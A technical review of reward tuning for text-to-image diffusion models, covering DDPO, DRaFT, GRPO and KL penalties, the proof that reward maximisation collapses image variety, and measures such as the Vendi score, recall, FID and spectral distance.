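# Training-time regularization against collapse in reward-tuned diffusion models

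## How image generators are tuned to a reward and why their variety shrinks

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt and random noise into a picture. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images from the internet. The resulting base model reproduces the collection's flaws as well as its strengths, so developers often train it further through reward tuning. This stage trains the generator to make images that score higher on a reward model, a second network that predicts which images people will prefer.

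Reward tuning raises the score but also tends to make the images for any one prompt more alike, a loss of variety called diversity collapse. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) shows six pictures of an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn from Stable Diffusion XL, an open generator, beside six that a tuned copy made from the same starting noise. The riders' poses and the backgrounds vary across the base model's pictures but hardly change across the tuned copy's. Near copies are of little use to someone who wants several images to choose from. Regularization is the general term for methods that restrain training to limit side effects like this one. The most familiar form here is the KL penalty, a term in the training loss that grows as the tuned model departs from the base model, but there are a number of alternatives.

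### Denoising, reward models and LoRA

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a program mixes a real image x₀ with random noise ε in known proportions, xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε, and the network learns to predict ε from the mixture, the prompt c and the step number t. Generation runs the other way. The sampler starts from pure noise, and at each denoising step it uses the network's noise prediction, ε̂, to estimate the finished image:

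x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜε̂) / αₜ

The sampler then mixes this estimate with a smaller amount of the predicted noise to get the slightly cleaner xₜ₋₁, and repeats. The early steps, when the picture is still mostly noise, determine the composition, and the later steps fill in detail. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) uses 50 steps and a sampler that adds no new randomness between them. With such a sampler, the prompt and the starting noise completely determine the image, so all the variety for one prompt comes from the starting noise. In this setting, collapse means that many different starting noises lead to much the same image.

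Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. The network learns a velocity, the direction along a straight line from a noise sample to an image, and the sampler follows it.

Reward models come from comparisons. For the one described by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, annotators ranked between four and nine images for each of 8,878 real user prompts, which gave 136,892 compared pairs. The network reads a prompt and an image and returns one number, f(c, x). Its training loss for each pair is

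−log sigmoid( f(c, preferred image) − f(c, other image) )

and this shrinks as the preferred image's score pulls ahead. On 6,399 comparisons kept out of training, ImageReward picked the human favourite 65.1% of the time. That sounds poor until one sees that two annotators agreed with each other only 65.3% of the time. PickScore and HPSv2, the other two common preference models, both start from a large network that matches images to text. HPSv2's makers hired annotators to judge pairs from many generators, while PickScore's data came from users of a web app who rated pairs they had generated themselves. All three models score a single image against its prompt. Whether the generator has already produced that image a hundred times makes no difference to the number.

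Most reward tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the base model's weights and trains a small addition to them. If a layer of the base model computes W₀x, the adapted layer computes W₀x + BAx, where B and A are thin matrices. A 1,000 by 1,000 layer has a million weights, while B and A together have 16,000 at rank 8, one of the settings Clark and colleagues use.

### Three ways to train on a score

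Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by trial and reward. It treats the denoising steps as a series of decisions. The sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step, so that each xₜ₋₁ is a random draw whose probability the model can compute, and the reward arrives once, at the end. In its plainest form, training follows the gradient

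r(x₀, c) · Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

averaged over many generated images. Steps that led to high-scoring images become more probable. Only the number r enters the formula, so the reward can be anything at all, a file size or a person's verdict included. The price is a great many samples. On the LAION aesthetic predictor, a network that rates images from 1 to 10, DDPO took 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4. Clark and colleagues maximised the same predictor more than 200 times faster with gradients.

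Their method relies on the reward model also being a neural network, so its score has a derivative with respect to every pixel. The chain rule carries that derivative back through the denoising steps into the generator's weights. Xu and colleagues had already used a version of this, called reward feedback learning (ReFL). ReFL runs a 40-step sampler to a random step between the 30th and the 40th, estimates the finished image from there, scores it, and backpropagates through that one step. They chose this range because ImageReward gave low scores to all estimates made before step 15, and its scores separated good outcomes from bad only from about step 30. ReFL also includes the ordinary denoising loss on captioned images to slow overfitting.

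Clark and colleagues' direct reward fine-tuning (DRaFT) runs the sampler to the end and scores the finished image. Backpropagating through all 50 steps worked rather badly, apparently because gradients explode as the number of steps grows. With HPSv2 as the reward, Stable Diffusion 1.4's score rose from 0.270 to 0.303 when trained through all the steps, and to 0.347 when trained through only the last. Xu and colleagues, however, had found training through only the last step very unstable. Neither paper explains this disagreement, which is odd because the two methods are similar enough that Clark and colleagues write both as one algorithm, with a setting at which they coincide.

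Training through only the last sampling step also changes what the model does at earlier steps, because every step uses the same weights. A gradient that passes through the nearly finished image can therefore still alter its composition. When Clark and colleagues switched on the LoRA weights only near the end of sampling, the images did not change substantially until the weights covered the last 10 to 20 of the 50 steps.

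Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) goes back to trial and reward. It began in language models and spread quickly: Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers on its use in generators since mid-2025. Most concern flow matching, whose deterministic sampler developers must first make random. For each prompt the model generates a group of G images, the reward model scores them, and each image receives an advantage,

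Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. Images above the group's average become more probable and images below it less so. Four images that score 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26 have advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.230, 0.232, 0.234 and 0.236 give exactly the same four advantages. The division by the standard deviation thus keeps the push at full strength even when the reward model can barely tell the images apart, which is the situation late in a collapse.

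The update multiplies each advantage A by a ratio ρ, the probability of a denoising step under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the image. Training maximises min(ρA, clip(ρ)A), where clip holds ρ within a narrow band around 1 so that one batch of images cannot move the model far. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. The survey's version puts the reference model in the denominator, which would measure drift since the start of training. The ratio should correct for the images having been sampled from the previous weights, so those weights belong in the denominator.

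### Why the best-scoring generator makes one picture

Without a penalty, all three methods climb toward the highest average reward for each prompt. Jena and colleagues prove that a generator which gets all the way there produces a single image. Fix a prompt, and let p(x) be the probability that the generator produces image x. The problem is to maximise ∫ p(x) r(x) dx, where p is nowhere negative and sums to one. Attaching the sum constraint with a multiplier μ turns the quantity into

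∫ p(x) [r(x) − μ] dx + μ

If r(x) were above μ anywhere, adding probability there would raise the total without limit, so μ must be at least the highest reward. Where r(x) is below μ, any probability lowers the total, so p(x) must be zero. Therefore μ equals the highest reward, and all the probability is on the image x* with that reward. This distribution is p(x) = δ(x − x*), a Dirac delta, which is an infinitely narrow spike.

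Suppose three images receive rewards of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10. A generator that always makes the first averages 0.30, and one that alternates between the first two averages 0.295. Maximizing the average reward therefore eliminates the second image over a difference of 0.01, which a reward model with 65% accuracy can hardly measure reliably. The proof does not depend on the training method or on what the reward measures, so it applies to DDPO, DRaFT and GRPO.

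This result assumes an unrestricted p. A real generator has a fixed architecture and perhaps only a rank-8 addition to train, so it may be unable to produce the spike. Jena and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that LoRA-tuned models lose most of their variety anyway. The result also describes only the end point of training, not how fast training gets there. In Clark and colleagues' runs on 45 animal prompts, the images improved at first and turned into near copies later, so for part of training the reward has risen and the variety has not yet gone.

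The theorem also assumes that a single image has the highest reward. If several images tie for the top reward, every way of dividing the probability among them is equally good, as Jena and colleagues note in their appendix. Exact ties are unlikely when a preference model returns a finely graded score, but they are routine when the reward only checks whether a picture contains three apples, since many different pictures pass. For rewards of that kind, the theorem does not predict collapse to one image.

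Equal rewards allow variety but don't preserve it. In a toy example, a generator has three possible outputs and one adjustable weight (a logit) for each. Two outputs earn reward 1 and have probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, while the third earns 0 and has probability 0.4, so the average reward is 0.6. The policy gradient on each weight is the output's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. That is 0.16 for the more common of the two tied outputs and 0.08 for the rarer one. Although the two are equally good, the more common one's lead keeps growing as long as the bad output has any probability left.

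### Whether the reward or the objective is at fault

Clark and colleagues attribute the collapse to deficiencies in existing rewards. On this view, the score omits something people want, and a better score would fix the problem. They tried two changes to the reward. The first was dropout, which randomly switches off part of the aesthetic predictor each time it scores an image, but the images collapsed even at a dropout rate of 95%. The second was an extra term that rewards dissimilarity between images in the same training batch. Giving this term a large weight increased variety within the batch but lowered the aesthetic score.

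Jena and colleagues argue that maximising expected reward causes the collapse, whatever the reward is, and the dropout result is good evidence for this. Averaged over all the random switch-offs, the predictor still gives each image one fixed score, so it is a new reward function with its own top image, and the proof still applies. The same is true of any repair that leaves the reward scoring images one at a time with a single best image. Their diagnosis therefore explains the collapse better than defects in the reward do, but those defects explain what kind of picture a model collapses to. When Clark and colleagues tuned a model on HPSv2, for instance, its images became more colourful and less photorealistic. The proof would not cover a reward that gives a wide range of images the same top score, or one that scores a whole set of images together, so better rewards could still help.

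Liu and colleagues, in their work on the Dirac delta, identify another cause in the training procedure. This kind of reinforcement learning uses only images the current model produces. Once the model favors a high-reward region, it samples there more often, and images it no longer produces contribute no gradient. A KL penalty can also act only on what the model still generates. Liu and colleagues tracked a model through GRPO training in a feature space fitted to human similarity judgements, and the region its images occupied shrank steadily. The toy example above shows the same dynamics on a smaller scale.

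Clark and colleagues and Jena and colleagues both use the phrase "reward hacking" for the loss of variety. The phrase is better kept for a different failure, in which the trained reward rises while real quality, or the score from a reward model left out of training, gets worse. Either failure can occur without the other. A generator that answers every request for a lighthouse with the same superb image has collapsed without reward hacking, while one that produces many different lighthouses, all garishly oversaturated, has hacked its reward and kept its variety. When Clark and colleagues rewarded images for being hard to compress and trained too long, they got strong high-frequency texture and an octopus with more than eight arms, which are signs of hacking visible in a single image. To detect hacking, Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 and tested on PickScore, a held-out reward. Collapse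 is visible only across a set of images, so a held-out reward that scores images one at a time will not detect it.

### Measuring variety

The most common measure of variety is the average distance between every pair of images in a set generated from one prompt. One such distance, LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), compares two images' activations inside a vision network position by position, with weights fitted to people's judgements of small patches. Moving the subject to the other side of the frame can therefore produce a large distance. DreamSim uses a feature space fitted to judgements about which of two whole images looks more like a third, so it responds more to layout, pose and content. DreamSim diversity is the average distance in that space.

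Any average distance becomes less sensitive to the number of distinct kinds of image as that number grows. If a generator makes m unrelated kinds of image equally often, and unrelated images lie at distance 1, two random draws are on average 1 − 1/m apart. Going from two kinds to four raises this from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from eight to sixteen raises it only from 0.875 to 0.94. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 measures capture the number of categories in a set, the evenness of the split and the separation between categories. Several measures beat average pairwise distance on all three counts. The data were text and simulated points, so the ranking may not carry over to images, but the saturation follows from the formula and applies to images too.

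Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, designed a measure that counts. For n images, fill an n × n table with the similarity of every pair, from 1 for identical images to 0 for images with nothing in common, and divide every entry by n. The eigenvalues λᵢ of this table are never negative and sum to one; roughly, each is the share of the set that one independent kind of image accounts for. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

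exp( −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ )

Suppose a generator returns ten images for "a dog", and nine are identical while the tenth is unrelated. The eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.1 and eight zeros. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325, and its exponential is 1.38, so the ten images have about as much variety as 1.4 distinct pictures. Other sets of ten compare as follows.

| Ten images for one prompt | Average pairwise distance | Vendi score |
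|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of one picture | 0 | 1 |
| Nine of one, one of another | 0.20 | 1.38 |
| Five of one, five of another | 0.56 | 2 |
| Ten unrelated pictures | 1 | 10 |

With only two distinct pictures, the average distance is already more than half its maximum. Real images are usually partly similar, and the Vendi score accounts for this. For example, two images with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a Vendi score of 1.75. The score depends heavily on the chosen similarity function and cannot exceed the number of images in the set. It also doesn't measure quality. Ten unrelated smears score 10, so Friedman and Dieng want a quality measure reported beside it.

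Other measures compare the tuned model with the base model. To measure recall, Jena and colleagues draw a sphere around each of the tuned model's images in a feature space, large enough to reach its tenth-nearest neighbour, and calculate the share of the base model's images that fall inside at least one sphere. A recall of 1 means the tuned model still covers everything the base model made. Each base image counts as either covered or not, so a region where the tuned model rarely produces images can count the same as one where it constantly does. Recall also falls when every image shifts in style, even if the images differ from one another as much as before.

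Fréchet inception distance (FID) has the same weakness in a stronger form. It summarises each set of images by the mean μ and covariance Σ of their features in a standard image classifier, and computes

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

which is zero when the two summaries match. More often researchers compute FID against real photographs, as a measure of quality, and there too it can mislead: across six generators Xu and colleagues found a rank correlation of just 0.09 between FID and human preference. Computed against the base model it adds together a change in what the images look like and a change in how much they vary.

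Jena and colleagues devised their spectral distance to measure only the change in spread. The eigenvalues of each covariance matrix give the spread along its main directions, and the distance is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of eigenvalues. Moving or rotating the whole cloud of features leaves it unchanged. To compare it with FID on a single feature, suppose the base model's images have mean 0 and variance 4. A tuned model with mean 0 and variance 1 has lost most of its spread, and its FID is 1. Another with mean 10 and variance 4 has changed style but kept all its spread, and its FID is 100. Their spectral distances are 9 and 0, so the two measures rank the models in opposite order. However, the spectral distance doesn't depend on which features vary, so a model that traded variety of pose for variety of colour could get a perfect score. It also penalises a model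 for being more varied than the base model, just as it does for being less varied.

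## Penalising distance from the base model

The proof that reward tuning ends in a single image assumes that training maximises reward and nothing else. A KL penalty adds a cost for departing from a reference model, usually the base model. For one prompt c, let p(x) be the probability that the tuned model produces image x, and q(x) the probability that the reference model does. Training then maximises

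Σ p(x) r(x, c) − β KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and the number β converts it into units of reward. (Images vary continuously, so strictly the sums are integrals.)

This formula penalises a loss of variety only lightly. If the base model makes ten compositions equally often and the tuned model makes only one of them, the divergence is log 10, or 2.3, and at β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.023. Going from a hundred compositions to one only doubles the penalty. For comparison, the HPSv2 score in one of Clark and colleagues' runs rose by 0.077. The penalty would be infinite for a true Dirac delta, because it concentrates a continuous distribution on a single point. The formula therefore rules out literally identical images, but still allows a single composition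 with small variations.

### From final images to denoising steps

For a diffusion model, this KL is out of reach. The probability of a finished image is a sum over every path of noisy pictures that could lead to it, and there are far too many paths to add up. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, therefore penalised an upper bound, the divergence between whole paths from x_T, the starting noise, to x₀, the image. The divergence between paths splits into two parts:

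KL(paths) = KL(final images) + average KL(routes to the same image)

The second part is never negative, so the divergence between paths is at least as large as the one between final images. It is also easy to break up. The probability of a path is the probability of its starting noise, which is the same for both models, times the probability of each denoising step. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the starting noise cancels:

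KL(final images) ≤ Σₜ E[ KL( p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ‖ q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ) ]

The average E runs over noisy pictures xₜ from the tuned model's own paths. Each step draws xₜ₋₁ from a Gaussian whose mean μ depends on the network and whose standard deviation sₜ is fixed. Between two Gaussians with the same standard deviation, the divergence is ‖μₚ − μ_q‖² / 2sₜ². The mean is a fixed combination of the noisy picture and the predicted noise, μ = aₜxₜ − bₜε̂, and both networks receive the same xₜ. Its contribution cancels, which leaves

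(bₜ² / 2sₜ²) · ‖ε̂ₚ − ε̂_q‖²

To compute the KL penalty, the program runs the tuned network and the frozen base network on the same noisy picture, takes the weighted squared difference between their noise predictions, and adds it up over the steps. With LoRA, switching off the added matrices recovers the base network, so the program doesn't need a second copy in memory. The formula requires a sampler that adds fresh noise, because the weight goes to infinity as sₜ goes to zero.

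For flow matching, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives a squared difference of velocities instead. Time t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the image, and with the paper's noise schedule the weight on the squared difference is proportional to (1 − t)/t. The same difference between the two networks' velocities therefore counts 81 times as much at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. This makes the penalty weakest at the noisy end, where composition takes shape and most of the variety originates.

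The bound also penalises a tuned model for taking different intermediate steps from the base model, even if both produce exactly the same images.

### The reward-weighted distribution

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, derive for diffusion models. Define a new distribution by

p*(x) = q(x) exp( r(x, c) / β ) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives r = β log(p*/q) + β log Z. Substituting that into the objective cancels q, and what remains is

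β log Z − β KL(p‖p*)

The first term does not depend on p, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when p equals p*. The best possible tuned model is therefore the reward-weighted distribution p*, which is the base model's distribution with each image's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and renormalised. The same argument works for whole paths, and adding up the probabilities of the paths that end in each image gives the same p*. In principle, then, the bound does not change the optimum, though a real sampler can only approximate it because the exact solution also reweights the starting noise.

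Dividing p* for one image by p* for another removes Z:

p*(x₁) / p*(x₂) = ( q(x₁) / q(x₂) ) · exp( (r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / β )

The tuned model's odds of producing one image rather than another are the base model's odds times a factor that depends exponentially on the reward gap between the two images. The table shows this for a common image and a rarer one, with base odds of 9 to 1.

| β | Factor for a reward gap of 0.1 | Odds if the rewards are equal | Odds if the rarer image scores 0.1 higher |
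|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 9 to 1 | 8.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 9 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 2,400 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 9 to 1 | 1 to 3 × 10⁴² |

In the last column, the preference flips at β = 0.1 / log 9, or about 0.046. Both images remain likely near that value, but when β is a few times higher or lower, one is much more likely than the other.

A good β is smaller than the reward gaps that matter and larger than those that do not. If the base model makes the three images from the earlier example, with rewards of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.10, equally often, then at β = 0.03 their shares are 58%, 42% and less than 0.1%. The poor image nearly disappears and both good ones remain, because the reward gap between the good images is much smaller than their gap to the poor one. When a reward model spreads its scores evenly over good and bad images, no β separates them as cleanly.

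### Whether the penalty is designed to collapse

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the odds formula to argue that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. It describes β = 0.001 as a common choice. At that strength, a reward gap of 0.1 leaves the lower-reward output with essentially no chance of being generated, so even an algorithm that solved the problem perfectly would return something close to a single answer.

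*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised objective has exactly one maximiser, which gives every output nonzero probability if the reference model does, and concludes that KL regularization prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but the conclusion is too strong, because an output with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will never be seen in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the situation better. It attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising expected reward, and treats the KL term as an opposing pressure whose strength must be tuned.

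The second criticism from GX-Chen and colleagues concerns equal rewards. Two equally good outputs with base odds of 9 to 1 stay at 9 to 1 for every β, so reward tuning never promotes the rarer one. They count this as a failure because they want all good outputs to be likely. But it suits anyone who only wants to keep the base model's variety, because the optimum preserves that variety exactly among equally rewarded images.

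In their experiments, however, the models collapsed further than this. They trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of KL strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. Unless the base model almost never answered 2, the optimum would have kept both answers, so the training dynamics must have added to the collapse, much as a plain policy gradient makes the more common of two equally rewarded outputs even more common.

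The proposed remedy is mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which changes the reward so that the optimum is flat across good outputs. The developer chooses a threshold τ. Among the sampled outputs that score at least τ, the one with the highest probability under the reference model becomes the anchor z. Every output y above the threshold then receives the reward

r(z) + β ( log q(z) − log q(y) )

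The extra term exactly cancels the base model's preference. If the base model favours one of two equally good outputs by 9 to 1 and β = 0.01, the rarer output gains 0.01 × log 9, or about 0.022, in reward, and the optimal odds become 1 to 1. Outputs below the threshold keep their ordinary reward.

With MARA, many of the runs on the 1-or-2 task gave both answers almost equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also compared MARA with RLOO, a similar algorithm without the change, on open-ended chat prompts. MARA had a higher held-out reward, 1.45 against 1.28. It averaged 4.14 distinct kinds of answer against RLOO's 3.88, a difference about as large as the standard errors, and scored slightly lower on a measure of variety in meaning, 0.186 against 0.192. In a drug-design task, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules and the baseline found 6,569.

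None of these experiments used images, and applying MARA to diffusion models raises two difficulties. MARA needs q(y), which diffusion models do not provide for finished images. Its bonus also grows as the base model's probability for an image shrinks. A strange image that the reward model wrongly scores highly would get a large bonus because the base model is very unlikely to produce it, so MARA removes some of the protection against reward hacking that the KL penalty provides.

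GX-Chen and colleagues also consider the divergence in the other direction, KL(q‖p). This forward KL weights each image by how often the base model makes it, so it is large when the tuned model drops something the base model produced. They warn against assuming that it preserves every kind of output. Its optimum is β q(x) / (Λ − r(x)), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, and this also concentrates as β shrinks, though far more slowly. For two equally common images with a reward gap of 0.1, the odds at β = 0.01 are about 20 to 1 under the forward KL and 22,000 to 1 under the ordinary KL. At β = 0.001, the forward KL gives odds of about 200 to 1. The direction of the divergence therefore does not guarantee variety, but it greatly affects what the optimum retains when β is small.

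### Two early systems

Fan and colleagues introduced DPOK, one of the first methods to tune a text-to-image model by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They trained LoRA weights on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the reward, one prompt at a time, with 20,000 generated images for each. The prompts tested colour, counting, location and combinations of objects, such as "A green colored rabbit" and "Four wolves in the park". For comparison, they also trained on 20,000 images from the base model, weighting each image in proportion to its reward and again using a KL penalty. Eight raters preferred the reinforcement-learning images for both quality and fidelity to the prompt.

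To test the penalty, Fan and colleagues trained on the rabbit prompt with and without it, and compared 50 images from each model. Without the penalty, some images had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes, while the penalised model scored well on both ImageReward and a separate aesthetic predictor. In a larger run on 104 prompts, average ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and the aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.39 to 5.43, but there was no unpenalised run to compare it with. They did not measure variety in any of these experiments.

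In their single-prompt runs, they gave the reward a weight of 10 and the KL term a weight of 0.01, which is equivalent to β = 0.001. The theoretical optimum at that strength is almost a spike, so any benefit from the penalty must have come from its effect on a short training run that stopped long before reaching the optimum.

A stronger penalty can still allow useful changes. Given the prompt "Four roses", the base model tended to draw whiskey, because Four Roses is a whiskey brand. DPOK made it draw flowers, and the average ImageReward rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Suppose the base model drew flowers one time in twenty and those two averages are typical scores for whiskey and flowers. Then β = 0.28 is enough to raise the share of flowers to nineteen in twenty. At the same β, a gap of 0.1 between two pictures of roses changes their odds by a factor of only 1.4. Correcting an error of this size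 does not require a penalty hundreds of times weaker.

Deng and colleagues took a different route to the same optimum with proximal reward difference prediction (PRDP). At the optimum, log(p/q) for a path equals r/β − log Z. Nobody can compute Z, but it is the same for every image of one prompt, so it vanishes when one subtracts the equation for one path from the equation for another:

log( p(a)/q(a) ) − log( p(b)/q(b) ) = ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

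PRDP generates several images per prompt and trains the model by regression on pairs of them. The regression fits each pair's difference in reward with the difference in their log-likelihood ratios between the tuned and base models, scaled by the penalty weight. The squared error is zero for all pairs only when the model has reached the reward-weighted distribution. Clipping limits the size of each update, and without it the images degenerated into noise during training.

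On 45 animal prompts, PRDP raised the HPSv2 score from 0.286 to 0.347, slightly more than DDPO, which had no KL penalty and reached 0.340. When training used more than 100,000 prompts, PRDP raised the score on those prompts from 0.269 to 0.318, while DDPO lowered it to 0.246. This contrast is weak evidence for the penalty, since the methods differ in other ways. Deng and colleagues attribute DDPO's failure to its reliance on normalising rewards separately for each prompt, which is impossible when training visits each prompt about five times. When they turned that normalisation off, DDPO became unstable on the 45 prompts as well.

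A better test varied β within PRDP, with the LAION aesthetic predictor as the reward. This predictor scores images without using the prompt, so a generator can earn a high reward while ignoring it. DDPO did this and made similar images for every animal. PRDP failed in the same way with β = 0.1, but with β = 10 it improved the aesthetic score and still drew the right animals. Scores on two held-out rewards, HPSv2 and PickScore, rose as β increased.

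With a β of 10 in the formula, an extra point on the ten-point aesthetic scale would multiply an image's odds by only 1.1, so the optimum would hardly differ from the base model. The value is probably this high because Deng and colleagues' published code averages the log ratios over the 50 denoising steps, whereas the formula adds them. Averaging makes the effective β at least 50 times smaller, so 10 becomes 0.2 or less. At 0.2, a one-point gain multiplies the odds by about 150. Values of β from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same reward scale and sum the KL in the same way.

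### Images the model no longer makes

The reward-weighted distribution is where training would end if it could search every possible image. In real training the penalty acts only on what the model still generates, as Liu and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*. The limit is visible in their gradient of the penalised objective, which is an average over images from the current model:

E[ ∇ log p(x) · ( r(x, c) − β log( p(x)/q(x) ) ) ]

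The KL term in effect lowers the reward for images that the tuned model makes more often than the base model and raises it for those it makes less often. Suppose training has reduced a composition's probability from 0.1 under the base model to one in a million. At β = 0.01, the composition gets a bonus of 0.01 × log 100,000, or 0.115, enough to make up for a reward deficit of 0.1. But the bonus has no effect unless the model draws the composition, and the chance of that happening even once in 20,000 images, the length of DPOK's single-prompt runs, is about 2%.

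The per-step penalty is less exposed to this problem than the formula suggests. At every noisy picture it visits, the squared difference compares two entire Gaussians, so it does not depend on sampling a rare outcome of that step. Every path also begins with fresh noise, however far the model has collapsed. At the first denoising step, the penalty therefore still covers all the starting points the base model would have had, and it pulls the tuned network's predictions back toward the base network's. The problem applies fully from the middle of the path onward, once the noisy pictures themselves have become alike. In Flow-GRPO's version, the (1 − t)/t weight also makes the pull at the start weak.

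Forward KL avoids this difficulty because it averages over the base model's images, including those the tuned model no longer produces. Fan and colleagues used two penalties of this kind in their supervised comparison. Strengthening the more effective one reduced oversaturation but also lowered the ImageReward score considerably.

### Preventing reward hacking or delaying it

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) conclude that a KL penalty mainly changes how quickly reward hacking develops. In their reinforcement-learning runs, models trained on preference rewards drifted toward recurring styles and colours, and models trained on a checker for object counts and positions left out the backgrounds. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but once a penalised run reached the same reward as an unpenalised one, its images looked hacked in a similar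 way. They offer this as an observation, without measurements or sample images. If the penalty mostly slows training down, a developer could get the same result by stopping an unpenalised run early.

The experiments with DPOK and PRDP cannot refute them, because neither compared models at equal reward. Partway through training, the PRDP run at β = 0.1 may have produced a model as good as the final one at β = 10, and then continued training.

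Flow-GRPO tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks and reports that KL regularization is not empirically equivalent to early stopping. With a suitable β, the penalised runs matched the reward of the unpenalised ones and preserved image quality, although they took longer. When PickScore was the reward, the unpenalised runs also preserved quality, but their images for each prompt became alike.

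In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues ran GRPO with and without a KL penalty on two generators and two rewards. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, DreamSim diversity fell from 0.647 to 0.376 without the penalty and to 0.401 with it. The penalty therefore prevented about 9% of the diversity loss, and in the other three generator-reward pairs it prevented between 3% and 10%. In three of the four pairs the penalised model also had the higher reward, so slower progress cannot explain its extra diversity. This suggests that the penalty did more than delay the collapse, although its effect was small at the strength they used.

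The disagreement over hacking may arise partly from comparing runs at different stages of training. At the start, the tuned and base networks are identical, so the squared difference and its gradient are both zero. The penalty grows as the model moves away from the base, and until it balances the reward, a penalised run is likely to follow much the same course as an unpenalised one, but more slowly. Comparing the two runs while reward is still climbing would give Liang and colleagues' result. Flow-GRPO adjusted β to keep the divergence small and nearly constant, which is closer to comparing runs that have settled.

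The penalty's effectiveness also depends on the kind of reward hacking. An image that the base model makes a million times less often than an ordinary picture needs a reward advantage of 13.8β to become as common, which is 0.138 at β = 0.01. A moderate penalty can therefore keep bizarre, high-scoring images rare. It offers little protection against the faults Liang and colleagues describe, such as strong colours and empty backgrounds, because the base model already produces these quite often and they need only a small reward advantage to become dominant.

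A penalty strong enough to suppress such faults would also hold back real improvements, since it applies to good and bad departures from the base model alike. Some later methods, including GARDO, therefore apply the penalty selectively. Comparing the ordinary, uniform KL penalty with early stopping requires a sweep over several values of β, like the one Jena and colleagues ran, rather than one run with the penalty and one without, and variety must be compared at equal reward.

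## Changing what the penalty compares the model with

The penalties described so far compare the tuned model with a frozen copy of the base model, on images the tuned model makes. Researchers object to both choices. Reward tuning should produce a better generator than the base model, so the more tuning succeeds, the more the penalty pulls the model back toward worse images. The penalty also gives little signal about compositions the tuned model no longer makes.

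In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give another reason to distrust the second choice. The tuned model drifts toward noisy pictures unlike those in the base model's pretraining data, and the base model's predictions are unreliable on such pictures. They tuned a video generator with β = 0.1, ten times the value they chose for their main comparisons. The divergence levelled off midway through training, but noise textures still appeared in the later videos.

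### Forward and reverse KL

The ordinary penalty is the reverse KL, KL(p‖q), which averages over the tuned model p. The forward KL, KL(q‖p), averages over the reference model q. Suppose the reference model generates a daytime scene half the time and a night scene the other half for the prompt "a lighthouse", and reward tuning makes the night scenes rarer.

| Share of night scenes after tuning | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
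|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| One in a million | 0.69 | 6.2 |

The reverse KL levels off at log 2, or about 0.69, because it weights the missing night scenes by how often the tuned model makes them. The forward KL always weights them by one half, so the penalty keeps rising.

For pictures that the base model hardly ever makes, reverse KL is instead the larger penalty. If a fifth of the tuned model's output is a garbled image that the base model makes once in a million tries, and the rest is still evenly split between day and night, the reverse KL is 2.3 and the forward KL is only 0.22. In principle, then, forward KL protects better against collapse, and reverse KL protects better against bizarre images that fool the reward model.

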